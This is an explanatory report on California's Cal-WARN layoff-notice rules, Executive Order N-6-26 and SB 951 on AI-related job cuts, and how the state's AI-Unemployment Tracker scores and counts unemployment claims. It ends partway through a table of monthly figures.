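# California's early-warning and layoff-notice reforms for AI-driven job cuts under Executive Order N-6-26

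## What notice must California employers give before a mass layoff?

The California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (Cal-WARN) requires employers at larger workplaces to give 60 days' written notice before a mass layoff, a closure or a long-distance move. It works alongside a 1988 federal law, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (federal WARN). In 2026 the state began to adapt this system to job losses caused by artificial intelligence (AI). In Executive Order N-6-26, signed on May 21, Governor Gavin Newsom told state agencies to look for early signs of such losses and to recommend changes to Cal-WARN. A public tracker of unemployment claims followed in June. On September 30 the governor signed SB 951, which adds AI disclosures to some layoff notices.

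The order did not itself change what employers had to do. The law firm Fisher Phillips told California employers in *California Governor Aims to Soften AI’s Impact on Workers* that it did not affect them right away. They still had to follow two older laws, which overlap a good deal but differ in ways that determine whether workers get advance notice.

### Why layoff-notice laws exist

A worker who learns of a layoff two months ahead can look for another job or start retraining while still being paid. The US Department of Labor states this purpose in its regulations, *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (eCFR, 1989). Notifying state and local governments lets them organize help before people lose their jobs and prepare for a jump in the number of job seekers.

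Members of Congress introduced the first layoff-notice bills in 1973, but the WARN Act did not pass until 1988 and became law without President Ronald Reagan's signature, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act*. The act gives workers time before a layoff but, despite the word "retraining" in its title, neither authorizes nor funds any training.

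California passed AB 2957, its own version of the federal law, in 2002, and it took effect on January 1, 2003. According to FindLaw's *California’s New Plant Shutdown/Mass Layoff Law*, legislators wanted to cover companies too small for the federal law and business decisions that put fewer people out of work. Assemblymember Paul Koretz wrote the bill, and his chief of staff told Los Angeles Business Journal reporter Bronstad that the federal law "didn't go far enough".

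### Federal WARN and Cal-WARN side by side

Federal and California notice laws can both apply to the same layoff, and the employer must then satisfy both. The main rules come from the federal *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* and from the state's guidance, *Layoff Services WARN*. The California Employment Development Department (EDD), which publishes that guidance, pays unemployment benefits and receives the notices.

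| | Federal WARN | Cal-WARN |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A business with 100 or more employees, leaving out part-timers | A workplace that has, or had within the past 12 months, 75 or more people, part-timers included |
| Layoffs | 50 or more people at one site within 30 days, if they are at least 33% of its workforce; or 500 or more, whatever the share | 50 or more people within 30 days, whatever the share |
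| Closures | Shutdown of a site, or of a unit within it, that costs 50 or more jobs | Closure of a covered establishment, whatever the number of jobs |
| Moves | No separate trigger | A move of 100 miles or more, or a call center's move abroad |
| Notice period | 60 days | 60 days |
| Recipients | The union, or each worker who has none; the state; one local government | Each affected worker; the EDD; the local workforce development board; the chief elected official of each city and county concerned |
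| Back pay and benefits | Up to 60 days | Up to 60 days |
| Civil penalty | Up to $500 a day for failing to notify local government | Up to $500 a day for failing to notify the public bodies |

Federal WARN's size test generally counts employees across the whole enterprise, while Cal-WARN's counts only those at a single facility, according to Fisher Phillips' *Workforce Reductions in California*. A chain with 2,000 workers in 40 small shops is therefore a covered employer under federal WARN, but if no shop reaches 75 people, none is a covered establishment under state law. An independent office of 80 people is covered under state law but not federal law.

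The two laws also differ on which workers count. Under federal WARN a "part-time" employee is someone who averages fewer than 20 hours a week, or who has worked fewer than six of the past 12 months. A full-time engineer hired in the spring can be a part-timer for this purpose in the summer. Cal-WARN ignores hours but keeps the six-month test, because it defines an employee as someone who has worked for the employer for at least six of the 12 months before notice is due. (The definition of a covered establishment actually says "persons", not "employees". The EDD applies the six-month test to that count as well.)

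### Mass layoff, relocation and termination

Section 1400.5 of the Labor Code defines Cal-WARN's three main triggers. Shouse Law Group's *Labor Code 1400.5* reprints the section in full.

A mass layoff is a layoff of 50 or more employees at a covered establishment during any 30-day period. A "layoff" is a separation from a position "for lack of funds or lack of work". This excludes people who resign or are fired for misconduct, but it applies regardless of why the work ran out.

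A relocation is a move of all or substantially all of an establishment's industrial or commercial operations to a place at least 100 miles away.

Cal-WARN defines a termination as the "cessation or substantial cessation" of operations at a covered establishment, meaning a closure rather than the firing of an individual employee. It sets no minimum number of job losses for a termination or a relocation. If a workplace had 80 people last autumn and has 20 left when it shuts, all 20 must receive notice, provided they meet the six-month test.

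The state definition of a layoff has no minimum length either. NASSCO, whose workers belonged to the Boilermakers union, told about 90 employees not to come back for four or five weeks and gave no 60-day notice. Everyone agreed that federal WARN did not apply, since it covers a temporary layoff only if it lasts more than six months, according to Justia's *Internat. Brotherhood of Boilermakers etc. v. NASSCO etc* (2017). NASSCO argued that a furlough was not a mass layoff under state law. The trial court disagreed and awarded the workers $211,405 in back pay and pension benefits, according to Proskauer's *International Bhd. of Boilermakers, et al. v. NASSCO Holdings Inc* (2018). The Court of Appeal upheld the ruling.

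Federal WARN is stricter than state law in how it counts layoffs spread over time. It adds together smaller groups of job losses at one site over 90 days, unless the employer can show that they had separate causes and were not an attempt to evade the law. Cal-WARN counts only layoffs within a 30-day period. Suppose a 150-person site lays off 30 people in March and another 30 in May, less than 90 days apart and for the same reason. Federal law treats this as one loss of 60 jobs, or 40% of the site, and requires notice. Cal-WARN does not, because no 30-day period contains 50 layoffs.

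### Who is outside the rules

Cal-WARN covers only industrial and commercial facilities. Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 2530* (2026) concludes that the legislature apparently meant to exclude public agencies, though the text does not say so explicitly. The law also exempts seasonal workers, and people hired for a particular project in broadcasting, film, construction, drilling, logging or mining, as long as they knew from the start that the job was temporary.

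Federal WARN and Cal-WARN differ most clearly in how they treat sudden business setbacks. Federal WARN lets an employer give less than 60 days' notice when "unforeseeable business circumstances" cause the layoff. The regulations give the example of a main client that unexpectedly cancels a big contract. The employer must still give as much notice as it can and briefly explain why the notice is late. Cal-WARN has no such exception and waives notice only for a physical calamity or an act of war. California needed an executive order to suspend the 60-day rule during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that suspension ended on July 1, 2021, according to the California Employment Development Department's *FAQs WARN*. A company that replaces staff with software on its own timetable would struggle to use even the federal exception, since under the regulations it is meant for sudden events outside the employer's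 control.

Both laws relax the notice requirement for a failing business that is trying to raise money or win customers, if news of a closure would jeopardize those efforts. Neither law extends this exception to mass layoffs. California also requires more proof. The employer must give the Department of Industrial Relations the relevant documents and an affidavit signed under penalty of perjury, and the department decides whether the exception applies.

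Federal law has further exemptions for strikes and lockouts, the end of a temporary project in any industry, and some workers whom the employer offers to transfer.

### What an employer owes for missing the deadline

Back pay is calculated almost the same way under both laws. For each day of violation, the employer owes the worker's final rate of pay or the average over the last three years, whichever is higher, plus the value of lost benefits, including medical bills that the employer's health plan would have covered. Back pay covers at most 60 days, or half the number of days the person worked for the employer if that is fewer. The half-tenure limit matters under federal law because recent hires are also due notice, so someone who had worked 100 days could claim no more than 50. Under Cal-WARN the limit should almost never matter, because a person needs about six months on the job to count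 as an employee, and half of that is more than 60 days.

According to Justia's *2009 California Labor Code* (2009), an employer's liability is reduced by any wages it pays during the violation period and any voluntary payments it had no legal duty to make. An employer can therefore send employees home on the day of the announcement and owe little or nothing extra if it keeps paying their wages and benefits for the full 60 days.

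Under section 1403, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, an employer that fails to notify the public bodies also faces a civil penalty, separate from back pay, of up to $500 for each day of violation. That comes to at most $30,000 for a full 60 days, regardless of how many people lost their jobs. The employer avoids the penalty if it pays the workers what it owes them within three weeks of ordering the layoff. Back pay makes non-compliance expensive. If 60 workers who earn $250 a day get no notice, and a court counts only the 43 or so working days in a 60-day period, the employer owes them roughly $645,000 before benefits.

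Workers mostly have to enforce these laws themselves. The US Department of Labor has no power to investigate or sue under federal WARN, so employees, unions and local governments must sue in federal court. California allows similar lawsuits in any competent court, and a judge may award attorney's fees to plaintiffs who win. The state's Labor Commissioner can also examine an employer's books, investigate a suspected violation and order temporary relief. If an employer acted in good faith, federal law lets a court reduce both the back pay and the penalty, while Cal-WARN's good-faith provision mentions only the penalty. Consistent with that, the court in the NASSCO case found that the company had acted in good faith and imposed no penalty, but let the back pay stand.

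### Two worked examples

For example, a company has a site with 300 full-time employees, all with more than a year's service. On December 1, it lays off 60 of them from several departments.

Cal-WARN applies because the site has more than 75 people and the company is laying off more than 50 within 30 days. The company must give notice by October 2.

Federal WARN does not apply. The company is large enough to be covered, and the 60 layoffs exceed the minimum of 50, but they make up only 20% of the site's workforce. A layoff must affect at least 33% of the site's workforce, which here means 99 people, or reach 500 people.

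Federal law could well require notice too if the 60 people were the site's entire customer-support department and the company closed that department. A "plant closing" under federal WARN includes the shutdown of a single operating unit within a site, and the regulations define such a unit broadly enough to include a distinct "specific work function". A plant closing requires at least 50 job losses but has no one-third test. This matters for AI-driven cuts because a company that automates one function may eliminate a whole unit rather than spread job losses evenly across the site.

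If the same site lays off 45 people, neither law requires notice, because the number is below 50. If the company lays off another 45 two months later, Cal-WARN still does not apply, because the two rounds fall in different 30-day periods. Federal law adds the rounds together, but the total of 90, or 30% of the original workforce, is below the 99 required for notice. The company therefore does not have to notify the workers or the state of either round.

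### What a notice had to contain in May 2026

Until the end of 2025, Cal-WARN notices only had to contain the information required by federal law. A notice to the state gives the site's address, a contact person, whether the layoff is permanent or temporary, the separation dates, and the number of affected workers in each job title. It also lists any unions and says whether senior workers have "bumping rights", which let them take the jobs of more junior workers. If workers have a union, federal law lets the employer notify the union instead of the workers. State law has no such provision, and CalChamber's *WARN Act Notice Content and Recipients* advises employers to write to both the union and every affected worker.

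SB 617, which Governor Newsom signed on October 1, 2025, added to the list of what a layoff notice must include from January 1, 2026. Most of the additions concern local workforce development boards. California has more than 40 of these boards, which oversee career centers where people can get help with a job search or find training, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 617* (2025). When a large layoff is coming, a "rapid response" team can meet the workers before they leave, explain unemployment benefits and point them to openings.

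Under SB 617 the employer has to choose one of three statements for its notice: it plans to coordinate services such as a rapid response session through the local board, it plans to do so through some other organization, or it does not plan to coordinate services at all. If it picks either of the first two, it must arrange the services within 30 days of the date of the notice. Whatever it picks, the notice must include:

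- a working email address and phone number for the local board, with a set description of what the boards offer
- a description of CalFresh, the state's food assistance program, with its helpline and a link to its website
- a working email address and phone number for the employer

The law doesn't penalize employers for choosing the third option. In *California Expands State WARN Act Obligations*, Heller and Wilger, two lawyers at the firm Littler, explain why an employer might do so. To promise services in the notice, a company may have to talk to the board beforehand, and so reveal its layoff plans before telling its own staff. The company could instead state that it has no current plans to coordinate, then work with the board once the notices are out. Declining doesn't prevent contact with the board, since the EDD says the local area contacts the employer after the department processes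 the notice. SB 617 mostly ensures that workers know whom to call. Heller and Wilger also find it unclear whether the new text must go into every notice, including those to officials who have no use for the CalFresh number, and advise employers to include it in all of them until this is clarified.

None of the required items is the reason for the layoff. Section 1401 of the Labor Code, as FindLaw reproduced it on January 1, 2026, does not mention AI or automation or require employers to state a cause. The federal rules come closest to requiring one when an employer gives short notice and has to explain why, or when it postpones a layoff. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) confirmed in July that existing law did not specifically require employers to say when AI or automation was behind a layoff. When the governor signed his order in May, a company that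 had replaced 60 people with software and one that had lost its biggest customer could have sent the state notices that differed only in names, dates and job titles.

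## What did Executive Order N-6-26 tell state agencies to do?

Newsom's order gave state agencies a list of tasks, several due between August and November 2026. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026) contains 14 numbered directives, four of which concern early warning or layoff notices: a review of research, a dashboard of unemployment data, recommendations on Cal-WARN, and a regular summary of what businesses say about technology and hiring.

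Executive Order N-6-26 was Newsom's third on AI. The first two, from September 2023 and March 2026, dealt mainly with how the state government should use and buy the technology. By May 2026, he was under pressure over private-sector jobs. According to Fisher Phillips, employers had cited AI in a wave of prominent tech layoffs, and labor groups had tied their support for Newsom's expected presidential campaign to his record on protecting workers from AI.

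### The directives and their deadlines

Most of the work fell to the Labor and Workforce Development Agency (LWDA), which oversees the EDD. The main directives with dates attached were:

| Task | Responsible body | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Review of research on AI's labor-market effects and on early warning signals | LWDA, the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development, and the Department of Finance | August 19, 2026 (90 days) |
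| Dashboard of AI's effects on employment, built on unemployment insurance data | EDD | August 19, 2026 (90 days) |
| Reviews of job training and of collective bargaining over new technology | LWDA | October 15, 2026 |
| Options for steering AI development toward the public good | Government Operations Agency | October 15, 2026 |
| Recommendations on Cal-WARN | LWDA | November 17, 2026 (180 days) |
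| Review of severance and other support for displaced workers | LWDA | November 17, 2026 (180 days) |
| Summary of business feedback on technology and workforce decisions | EDD | Twice a year through the end of 2027 |

For the research review, three agencies had to summarize existing academic work on how AI and other technological shifts could affect California's labor market, including whether some demographic groups might suffer more than others. They also had to cover best practices on "early economic warning signals", though only "to the extent practicable". The order did not commission new studies. The agencies were to consult academics, industry and other parts of the state government as appropriate. The Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses* (2026), also lists labor experts, but the signed order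 does not mention them.

The EDD could build the dashboard from unemployment insurance data it already collects when it processes claims, without asking employers for anything. The order also allowed the department to consult leading AI labs that had published related data.

The directive on Cal-WARN, a single sentence, required the LWDA to recommend "revisions and updates" that would make the act responsive to emerging industry trends and a source of "early warning data" on them. Providing such data is a new purpose for a law that mainly gives workers time to prepare and local services time to organize. To use notices as data, the state probably needs employers to report something it can count, such as a reason for each layoff. But the directive left the content of the recommendations open and did not mention longer notice, smaller layoffs or a disclosure about AI.

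The Daily Journal interviewed two employment lawyers, Rosenquist and Baca. Rosenquist thought the review could lead to earlier notice, a broader set of events that trigger it, and more detailed disclosures about AI's role. Baca expected it to be difficult to define AI and to determine whether it had directly displaced a job.

The signed order gives the Cal-WARN recommendations a deadline of 180 days from May 21, which is November 17. The governor's announcement also gives 180 days, and Fisher Phillips told its readers to expect them by mid-November. Dechert's *Governor Newsom's AI Executive Order* lists the Cal-WARN review among the items due by October 15, but the order gives that date only for the reviews of collective bargaining and training and for the options on public-good AI.

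The three agencies had to give the research review to the governor, and the LWDA had to do the same with its Cal-WARN recommendations. Neither directive required publication, although Dechert also wrote that reports were due to be published by August 19.

### Do employers have to give the EDD feedback?

Twice a year through the end of 2027, the EDD must include "a summary of feedback from businesses" in its California Labor Market Review, which the governor's announcement describes as the state's monthly jobs report. The summary must cover how adopting technology affects companies' hiring and other workforce decisions.

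A company can shrink for years by not replacing people who leave, without ever sending a Cal-WARN notice or causing a rise in unemployment claims. Of the order's data sources, only the business feedback could reveal this kind of cutback in hiring.

Law firms differ on whether the directive requires employers to report. Reed Smith lists it as a requirement for "biannual employer reporting", and Ogletree thinks it might oblige employers to report data. K&L Gates' *California Lays the Groundwork for More Sweeping AI Workforce Regulation* (2026) and Littler treat it as a duty of the EDD.

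The signed text supports the second reading. The paragraph assigns a duty only to the EDD. It does not require companies to respond, give them a form or deadline, or set a penalty for ignoring the department. As far as this order goes, an employer can decline a request for feedback.

The summaries will reflect the businesses that chose to answer, and a company that has just replaced staff with software has little reason to report it. The order doesn't specify how the EDD should collect the feedback or how many companies it should hear from. Unless the department uses a consistent method, results could change from one summary to the next just because different companies replied.

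### Severance, training and sharing the gains

The rest of the order deals with what happens to people after they lose their jobs and with who profits from AI. By November 17, the LWDA had to review the safety net for displaced workers, including severance pay, compensation in stock or other equity, and temporary subsidized jobs. Where practicable, it had to compare California's practices with those of other countries. The directive requires only a review and any recommendations, although Littler described "required severance" as one of the order's themes.

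The LWDA also had to plan how to enroll more people in the state's Work Sharing program, which the order describes as underutilized. In this program, an employer that needs to cut costs reduces everyone's hours instead of laying some workers off, and the workers receive partial unemployment benefits for the lost time.

The LWDA had to check by October 15 whether existing training programs suit growing industries. The EDD and the local workforce development boards had to write an "AI playbook" for helping workers laid off from occupations exposed to AI. Other paragraphs of the order cover employee-owned companies, AI adoption by small businesses, and a single website where Californians can find the social services they qualify for. The Government Operations Agency's options for public-good AI could include voluntary or mandatory programs that direct part of AI companies' revenue to uses the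 market would not otherwise fund.

Agencies also had to consider Engaged California, an online program the state uses to ask residents for their views. Newsom had opened a new round in May on AI's economic and labor impacts.

The governor's office announced that the state would explore "universal basic capital concepts" and improve its tracking of hiring and payroll trends, but the order's directives mention neither universal basic capital nor payroll data. The closest provisions are the paragraph on worker ownership and the EDD's summary of business feedback.

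### Why the order created no new duties for private employers

A California governor can direct the agencies under the governor's control, but only the Legislature can change Cal-WARN's permanent requirements. The order stays within that limit. It doesn't declare an emergency or suspend any rules, unlike the pandemic order that suspended the 60-day rule. Its mandatory directives all apply to state bodies, and it only "requested" that colleges and universities act. DLA Piper (2026) likewise distinguished mobilizing experts to develop policy from imposing direct obligations on businesses.

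Akin Gump's *California Governor Issues Executive Order Directing Review of AI Workforce Impacts* concludes that the order "does not have the force of law". That is a fair description for private companies, but the order carries more weight inside the state government because the heads of the LWDA and the EDD answer to the governor, who set their deadlines.

But nobody outside the government can enforce those deadlines. Under a clause at the end, the order creates no right or benefit enforceable in court against the state, its agencies or "any other person". A union could not use the order to sue the LWDA for missing the November 17 deadline, and a laid-off worker could not rely on it in a claim against a former employer.

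### How unions and employers received it

Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, gave the order a lukewarm welcome. She told the Daily Journal that parts of it offered "a little sliver of hope" and pointed to its language on collective bargaining. Her federation was already a sponsor of a more concrete measure in the Legislature, SB 951, which later became law (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

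Most of the published reaction on the employers' side came from advisers who told companies to prepare for what might follow. Young (2026), the HR compliance director of an employers' group, read the order as a sign that Cal-WARN could change. K&L Gates urged employers to start preparing immediately because they might soon face additional requirements.

Fisher Phillips was less concerned, and saw the order as a deliberate choice to "study first and legislate later". It suggested that the 180-day review could help employers while SB 951 was pending, presumably because opponents of the bill could ask legislators to wait for the LWDA's advice. The firm also warned that the Legislature might act on its own.

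The Legislature passed SB 951, and Newsom signed it seven weeks before the LWDA's recommendations were due. The new law does not change Cal-WARN's coverage thresholds, 60-day notice period or penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. It makes only one of the changes that Rosenquist had predicted in May, the one on disclosure. Earlier notice and broader triggers were still open questions for the LWDA.

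Newsom signed three other bills on AI and surveillance at work at the same time. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) presents the package as building on the May order. Gonzalez was warmer about these laws than she had been about the order. She said workers had demanded that California take the lead in regulating workplace AI and that the state was beginning to do so, though unions would have to keep pushing. The headline of *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) shows that the unions had wanted more.

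### What the agencies had delivered by early December 2026

Newsom announced the dashboard, called the California AI-Unemployment Tracker, on June 25, eight weeks before the deadline, in the Governor of California's *California becomes the first state to launch a tool* (2026). The EDD built it with the California Policy Lab, a research center at the University of California, and the governor's office called it "an early warning system". The first analysis found no statewide rise in unemployment claims from occupations with high AI exposure, meaning those where AI can do or already does many of the tasks.

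Some training work had also begun by the summer. The state had given the California Workforce Association nearly $750,000 to develop an AI strategy for the 45 local workforce development boards, according to the Employment Development Department's *Introducing The Nation’s First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026). This strategy partly overlaps with the AI playbook, but the EDD does not call it a playbook. The LWDA had also announced AI-Ready California, a pilot program that offers a short credential in AI literacy.

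Searches in early December found no public copy of either of the two documents that matter most for layoff notices, the research review due in August and the Cal-WARN recommendations due in November. Without them, it is impossible to tell which warning signals the agencies favored or what changes to Cal-WARN the LWDA wanted. Both may well exist, since the order let the agencies deliver them privately and new state documents can take months to appear in search results.

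Other accounts of the state's work add little. In the Employment Development Department's *EDD Issues Statement on New U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistic AI-Exposure Categories*, the director listed the tracker, the money for local boards and the AI-literacy pilot as the response to the order, but did not mention a research review. Giella's December 3 article on state AI-layoff laws covers SB 951 but not the LWDA's recommendations. These omissions are weak evidence, since the EDD was not in charge of the review and the recommendations had been due only 16 days before Giella's article appeared.

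The searches also found no summary of feedback from businesses. In July, the Employment Development Department's *AI and the Labor Market* included the tracker and a calendar of monthly updates but no such summary. The order gives no date for the first summary, so the department was not late.

Even if the LWDA delivered its recommendations on November 17, they came too late for the 2026 legislative session, which ended in August. Any proposal that requires changing the Labor Code has to wait until the 2027 session.

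### Does the order continue under the next governor?

It will also have to wait for a new governor. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, about seven weeks after the recommendations were due. On November 3, 2026, voters chose Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, to succeed him (Kuang, 2026, *It's official*). Becerra defeated Steve Hilton, a Republican whom President Trump had endorsed (Trageser, 2026, *Xavier Becerra beats Trump-backed Steve Hilton in California governor's race*).

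The order has no expiry date and does not lapse when Newsom leaves office. A California governor's orders generally stay in force until a successor rescinds or replaces them. The EDD therefore still has to summarize business feedback through the end of 2027 unless Becerra amends or withdraws the order, which he can do without the Legislature's approval.

The tracker depends less on Becerra's decision, because the EDD could keep publishing its own unemployment data without an order. The department has already scheduled an update for January 14, 2027. SB 951 is safer still, because a governor cannot repeal a statute alone. But Becerra could ignore the Cal-WARN recommendations, and even if he adopted all of them, employers' duties under the act would stay the same until the Legislature passed a bill.

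## How does California's AI unemployment tracker work, and what has it found?

The tracker is the only part of the early-warning work Newsom ordered that the public can inspect. The California Policy Lab built it with the EDD and sorts unemployment claims by how much of each claimant's former job AI could do or already does. Through October 2026, statewide claims from the occupations most exposed to AI had not surged. Claims rose after 2022 among college graduates, in the San Francisco Bay Area, and in technology industries, but the tracker's data cannot show whether AI was the reason.

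### From a claim form to a monthly count

Workers who apply for unemployment benefits pick the occupation of their lost job from a drop-down menu, and the Employment Development Department does not verify the choice. The California Policy Lab gives each occupation two AI exposure scores, one based on what AI could do and one on what people use it for, and assigns each claimant the scores of the occupation they picked. *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) divides claimants into high, moderate and low exposure groups and counts each group's claims by month.

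The count covers initial claims, which include reopened claims as well as first applications. Someone who goes back to work, skips at least a week of benefits and then reopens the old claim within the same benefit year is counted again. Someone who works on and off can therefore appear several times.

Anyone can download the figures and break them down by age, education, gender, industry, race and ethnicity, or region. The 14 regions are based on where claimants live, not where they worked. The EDD withholds figures for groups with very few claims to protect confidentiality, and it may revise earlier months as late claims come in.

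### Tasks that a language model could speed up

The "potential" score comes from a 2024 paper by Eloundou and colleagues from OpenAI and universities. They started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Human annotators judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time needed for each of 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. ChatGPT rated the tasks separately, and its rating settled disagreements among the annotators.

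An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by how important each task is to the job:

score = sum of (importance × task score) ÷ sum of importance

In their technical appendix, Hyman and colleagues illustrate this with a gambling cage worker, who exchanges chips for cash in a casino. Suppose the job has three equally important tasks. Recording sales scores 1, executing sales scores 0.5 and logging phone calls scores 0, so the occupation scores 0.5.

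According to California Policy Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions about the California AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026), a score of 0.5 means that AI could affect about half of a job's tasks, on average. But an occupation would also score 0.5 if AI could speed up all of its tasks only with extra software that had yet to be built, because Eloundou and colleagues chose to give such tasks half credit. That score puts the occupation in the high-exposure group, which starts at 0.49. If the credit were 0.4, the occupation would score 0.4 and drop out of the group unless the cut-off moved as well.

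Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed*, tested how much this choice matters. They had seven openly available language models rate the O\*NET tasks again, then varied the credit for tasks that need extra software from 0 to 1. The version of their index adjusted to match Claude usage counted fewer exposed workers than the original scores did when those tasks got half credit, but more when they got none. The researchers say no data can settle how much credit to give.

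The original ratings also date from 2023. In their updated instructions, Mouchel and colleagues assume a system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software, so some tasks that needed extra software in 2023 may not need it now. Keeping the ratings fixed means that a change in the monthly count cannot come from a change in the scores, but the high-exposure group may leave out occupations whose tasks AI has only recently become able to do.

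### Tasks that people bring to Claude

The "observed" score measures how much people use AI for an occupation's tasks, rather than what AI is capable of doing. It comes from the Anthropic Economic Index, in which the AI company Anthropic matched conversations with its model Claude to O\*NET tasks. The tracker uses conversations from December 2024 and January 2025. Researchers take each task's share of Claude use, split it equally among the occupations that include the task, and add up the results for each occupation.

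For example, suppose recording sales accounts for 60% of Claude use, executing sales for 30% and logging phone calls for 10%. Casino cage workers and online merchants both do the two sales tasks, but only cage workers log calls. The cage workers' score is half of the 60%, plus half of the 30%, plus all of the 10%, or 55%. Online merchants get the remaining 45%.

Claude's use is spread over thousands of tasks, so observed exposure scores are very small. Computer programmers, at 6.16%, score far above most occupations. The cut-off for high observed exposure, 0.107, is evidently also a percentage, so an occupation enters the high group once its tasks make up about a thousandth of Claude use. This cut-off can't be compared with the potential score's cut-off of 0.49.

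| Exposure group | Potential score | Share of claims, 2023–25 | Observed score | Share of claims, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.49 or more | 30.3% | 0.107 or more | 38% |
| Moderate | 0.12 to 0.48 | 39.6% | 0.011 to 0.106 | 49% |
| Low | below 0.12 | 30.2% | below 0.011 | 13% |

The California Policy Lab defines high exposure as the top 25% of scores and low exposure as the bottom 25%. The two groups do not each make up a quarter of all claims, as the table shows. Customer service representatives and software developers are in the high group, while heavy truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the low group. Hyman and colleagues also tried stricter definitions of high exposure, down to the top 1%, which made the peaks in claims sharper but did not change the overall trend.

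The potential and observed scores often agree, with a correlation of 0.55 across occupations, but they can differ widely. Proofreaders have a potential score of 97.5%, among the highest of any occupation, yet account for only 0.04% of Claude use, which on its own would put them in the moderate group. Telephone operators have a potential score of 89.5% and account for 0.00% of Claude use.

Mouchel and colleagues point out that workers in an occupation with a low observed score may still be using AI, through another company's model or a specialized product, as many lawyers do. Claude's users are also concentrated in technology jobs. Hyman and colleagues reran their statewide analysis with a newer Anthropic measure, released in March 2026, and again found no break in the trend. The newer measure is partly built from the potential ratings, which weakens this check. Any task that those ratings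 put at zero stays at zero, however often people use Claude for it.

### Following one claimant

Suppose a bookkeeper in Los Angeles loses her job in early October and files for benefits. Bookkeeping clerks have a potential score of 0.802, but she does not receive that score because unemployment claims use an older, coarser list of occupations, the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. That list puts her under code 219, "Computing and Account-Recording Occupations".

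Code 219 corresponds to 16 of the detailed occupations that have exposure scores. The California Policy Lab averages those scores, weighting each occupation by the number of people who worked in it in California in May 2021. General office clerks, who have a score of 0.576, make up 20.7% of these workers. Secretaries, who have a score of 0.644, make up 13.0%, and bookkeeping clerks make up 12.9%. The weighted average for all 16 occupations is 0.533, which is above 0.49, so her claim falls in the high-exposure group for October. The researchers repeat the calculation with the observed scores.

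The same average applies to everyone who picks code 219. Stock clerks, who make up 19.7% of the total, have a potential score of only 0.182, which on its own would mean moderate exposure, but a stock clerk who picks this code still counts as highly exposed. So does a sports umpire, since umpires are also among the 16 occupations.

These mistakes matter less for a count of tens of thousands of claims than for one person, but they do not simply cancel out. If some people in the high group did work that AI can do little of, and some in the other groups did work that it can do, the groups will look more alike than they are. Careless choices from the menu have the same effect. A modest rise in AI-related job loss could therefore be harder to detect than you would expect with a dataset this large.

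### What the June 2026 report found

Hyman and colleagues compared claims before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, using data from January 2019 through May 2026. They left out March 2020 to January 2022, when the pandemic caused an enormous spike.

Statewide, claims from the high, moderate and low exposure groups moved roughly in parallel, and no large gap opened after ChatGPT's release. High-exposure claims rose in mid-2022 and mid-2023, but within the normal seasonal pattern. Both scores gave this result. Hyman and colleagues note that this finding agrees with a study by Yale's Budget Lab, which found no significant trend in the AI exposure of unemployed people nationally.

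High-exposure occupations accounted for 30.3% of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8% in 2017–19. The researchers describe the share as broadly stable and found no statistically significant increase, though 2.5 percentage points would be roughly 4,000 claims a month at 2026 levels. The difference may not reflect a higher risk of losing a job, because the tracker counts claims without dividing them by the number of people employed. If high-exposure occupations employed a larger part of the workforce than before the pandemic, they would produce more claims even if each worker's risk stayed the same.

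The slight statewide rise came from larger increases in a few groups. Among people with a bachelor's degree, monthly claims from high-exposure occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023. By May 2026 they had fallen to about 16,000, some 23% above the November 2022 level. Graduates from low-exposure occupations also filed more claims, but the increase was smaller and the figures were noisier.

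California Policy Lab's press release, *California Launches First-in-the-Nation Tool Linking AI Exposure to Unemployment Insurance Trends* (2026), attributes these numbers to people with a master's degree or PhD, which looks like a mistake. Bachelor's graduates filed about 32% of new high-exposure claims in 2023–25, or around 16,000 when the monthly total is 50,000. People with higher degrees filed about 14%, or 7,000.

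In the Bay Area, claims from occupations with high observed exposure rose by more than 50% after ChatGPT's release and stayed higher than in the rest of the state. The tracker's Bay Area region covers San Francisco, San Mateo, Santa Clara and San Benito counties but excludes Oakland and the rest of the East Bay, which form a separate region.

The increases in technology were largest in two broad industries, Information and Professional Services, where high-exposure claims surged in 2023. Claims remained elevated in Professional Services, which includes many software developers, but in Information they had fallen back to their pre-ChatGPT level by the time the tracker launched.

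To measure these differences, Hyman and colleagues set claims in each group to 100 in November 2022 and subtracted one group's index from another's. They consider the comparison between high-exposure workers in the Bay Area and those in the rest of California some of their strongest evidence, because the gap between the two groups had not been widening before ChatGPT's release. Among graduates, however, the gap between high- and low-exposure workers was already changing before then. Each comparison uses one figure per group per month and has no margin of error, and the researchers present the results as a description, not an estimate of AI's effect.

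The tracker shows no large differences by race, gender or age. The finding on age is the least informative, because young people are less likely to claim unemployment benefits. The tracker's charts leave out claimants aged 16 to 25 because there are too few of them for a reliable trend. Other research, however, has found that employment fell most among entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI.

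### The monthly releases since June

The data for October were due on November 12. According to California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), high-exposure claims fell slightly that month on both measures, and the changes were within the range of recent fluctuations. The published figures are three-month averages, which smooth out some of the noise:

| Data for | High potential exposure, previous month to this month | High observed exposure, previous month to this month |
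|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | 52,300 to 52,800 | 70,300 to 72,500 |
| August 2026 | 52,800 to 52,200 | 72,500 to 71,800 |
| September 2026 | 52,200 to 49,900 | 71,800 to 65,300 |
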